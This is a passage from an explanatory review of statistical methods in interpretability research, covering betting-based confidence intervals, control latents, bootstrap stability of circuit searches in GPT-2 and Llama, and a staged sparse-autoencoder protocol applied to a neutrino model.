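where λ is the stake, chosen using only earlier scores. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The 95% interval contains every m for which it is currently below 20. If every prompt scored 0.97 and the stake were always 0.5, the largest that Asiaee allows, the interval would exclude an average of 0.90 after 88 prompts.

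Asiaee tested both versions on circuits in GPT-2 small for the task of naming who receives an object. Restoring the activations of 13 attention heads recovered 97% of the clean score on average. The betting method needed 102 prompts to establish a recovery of at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,875. To establish at least 95%, the betting method needed 357 prompts and the simpler method needed more than 2,000. In separate tests with 500 runs per setting, including some where the intervals were checked after every ten samples, the intervals contained the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level.

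These guarantees apply to one claim chosen in advance. For a list of 48 latents, Asiaee's simplest recommendation is the Bonferroni correction, which requires the money to reach 960 units instead of 20. In the example with scores of 0.97, that would take 200 prompts instead of 88, and correcting for all 16,384 latents would take 370. The correction therefore adds fairly few prompts to the test of each latent, so the main reason to screen is to have fewer latents to ablate.

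Asiaee also tried choosing interventions adaptively, running more tests of the kinds that had already failed and weighting the results to keep the average correct. In one comparison, the adaptive method took a median of 118 samples to show that a simplified network's agreement with the original was below 70%, while ordinary random sampling took 88. In another, it took 3,800 samples to show agreement of at least 90%, while random sampling took 1,217. The comparison is rough, with only five runs of each method, but random sampling looks like the better default.

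A valid interval can still describe the wrong quantity. Asiaee limits recovery scores to between 0 and 1, so a patch that pushes the output in the wrong direction scores zero instead of a negative value. The interval also cannot show that the score captures the mechanism the researcher cares about.

### Null, matched and positive controls

A test that rejects meaningless candidates may still accept latents that don't do what their labels suggest. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined this with SAEs for two Pythia models, using 60% of the data to train the SAEs, 20% to label latents and 20% to test them. A latent passed the labelling stage if some next word was more than four times as common as usual when the latent was active. All 16 null candidates, such as random directions and scrambled latents, failed this test.

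The study then ablated latents that had passed easily and tested whether predictions of the associated word worsened more than other predictions. Of 600 latents, 405 had enough data and a suitable control, meaning a latent from the same layer with similar activity but a different associated word. Ablation supported the label for 45% of the selected latents and 0.5% of the controls. The association is therefore informative, but more than half of the most strongly associated latents still failed the causal test.

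Some of those failures could be errors in the test. To check, the study ablated directions built from the gradient of the word's logit, which should affect that word. In the larger model, this often produced the wrong pattern, so failures there are hard to interpret. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the selected latents. Since the directions were designed to have strong effects, the test probably misses more than 10% of real but weaker effects. Activating latents where they were normally inactive supported 65% of the labels, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

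Controls also help show that an effect is specific. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) set two conditions for latents thought to detect ungrammatical sentences. Ablating them had to raise the probability of such sentences more than ablating an equal number of random latents did, and had to leave well-formed sentences almost unaffected. An edit that simply damages the model might meet the first condition but would probably fail the second.

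### Repeating the search

The list of candidates may change with the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG, the gradient-based circuit search, in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters. They drew 100 bootstrap samples (same-size samples drawn with replacement from the original prompts) and repeated the search on each. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them.

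The average was 0.56, meaning that two circuits of equal size would share 72% of their connections. The figure was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, so 0.56 may exaggerate how much the results depend on the sample.

The search settings mattered even more. In one Llama model, changing how the search combined scores and replaced activations reduced the overlap with a reference circuit to 0.09. Part of that drop comes from the difference in circuit size, because a circuit with 10 connections can have an overlap of at most 0.36 with one that has 28. Many of the circuits also worked badly. On the task of naming who receives an object, that model's circuits gave different answers from the full model on 69 to 82% of prompts. Some of the instability may therefore come from searches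 that never found a working circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also ablated connections one at a time in GPT-2 small. A connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average, and gradient estimates often varied by more than their average. Averaging over many prompts reduces this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 1,000 prompts give a standard error of about 3% of the mean. Strong connections should then appear in nearly every sample, while those near the cut-off appear in only some.

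Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Applying this check to the screening step requires no further runs of the model, because a researcher can save every latent's attribution on every prompt, resample the prompts 100 times, and report how often each latent appears on the list.

Circuits also vary with the wording of the prompt. Wu and colleagues searched for a circuit on each prompt separately in a subject–verb agreement task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and the groups shared almost no connections. A more accurate gradient score made circuits from different samples of the same template more alike, but the differences between templates remained.

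Bayat Makou and colleagues found that two circuits with different connections can still work in the same way. But Wu and colleagues also report that patching a circuit found on one sentence to make plural verbs more likely in another made singular verbs more likely instead. Munigety found that latents for names often kept responding to the right names when the prompts changed, but that ablating them had much weaker effects. Keeping each template in one set, as in step 2, ensures that the confirmation prompts test whether effects hold on new templates.

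### A staged protocol in a neutrino model

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) applies a staged protocol to PolarBERT. This model predicts which direction a neutrino came from, using pulses of light recorded by IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. It summarises each event in 256 numbers, and the researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on those summaries.

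They divided a million simulated events into five separate sets. Most went to training and checking the SAE, 7% to finding candidates, 6% to validating them and 2% to interventions. They set the thresholds for each stage before running its test. For association, they looked for latents that separated clean events from events dominated by less reliable pulses. They measured this separation as the probability that a latent is more active on a random event of one kind than on a random event of the other, so 0.5 is chance.

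The selectivity test compared events matched for brightness, number of pulses and other properties. One latent had looked promising because clean events were 15 times as common as usual among the 1% of events where it was most active. After matching, its selectivity score was 0.51.

| Stage | Latents |
|---|---|
| In the dictionary | 1,024 |
| Ranked as candidates by association | 13 |
| Kept after selectivity checks | 2 primary and 1 secondary |
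| Kept only as a "support" latent | 1 |
| Rejected | 9 |
| Validated latents that affected the predicted direction | 0 of 3 |

Removing the best latent, which responds to bright, clean events, changed the error in the predicted direction by 0.03 degrees. Removing unrelated latents with similar activity changed it by 0.02 degrees, while replacing the whole summary with its average changed the prediction by 56 degrees. Removing 194 latents with similar response patterns all at once also had no effect, so redundancy among them doesn't seem to explain the result.

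The researchers then trained a second output module to predict the size of the error from the same 256 numbers. Removing the bright-clean latent increased the predicted error by about a third, so the latent causally affected this output even though it was only correlated with the first one.

To check how much the results depended on the SAE, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues repeated the analysis with three more random seeds. All four SAEs had a version of the bright-clean latent, and it passed every selectivity check in three. The other primary latent passed only in the first. In one SAE, removing the whole family of latents for clean events did change the predicted direction, by about 10 degrees, but only because the family happened to include a support latent, so testing the family only as a whole would have given the wrong explanation.

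The original support latent became more active on average as events got brighter, but it failed the selectivity checks because its activity didn't reliably distinguish bright events from dim ones. Removing it still increased the direction error by 11 to 15 degrees. Raising its activity above normal also increased the error, so it seems to keep the summary in a range that the direction module can use. Testing only selective latents for causal effects would have missed this latent, which had the largest effect on the predicted direction. When the aim is to find causes, selectivity is therefore more useful for naming latents than for choosing which ones to test.
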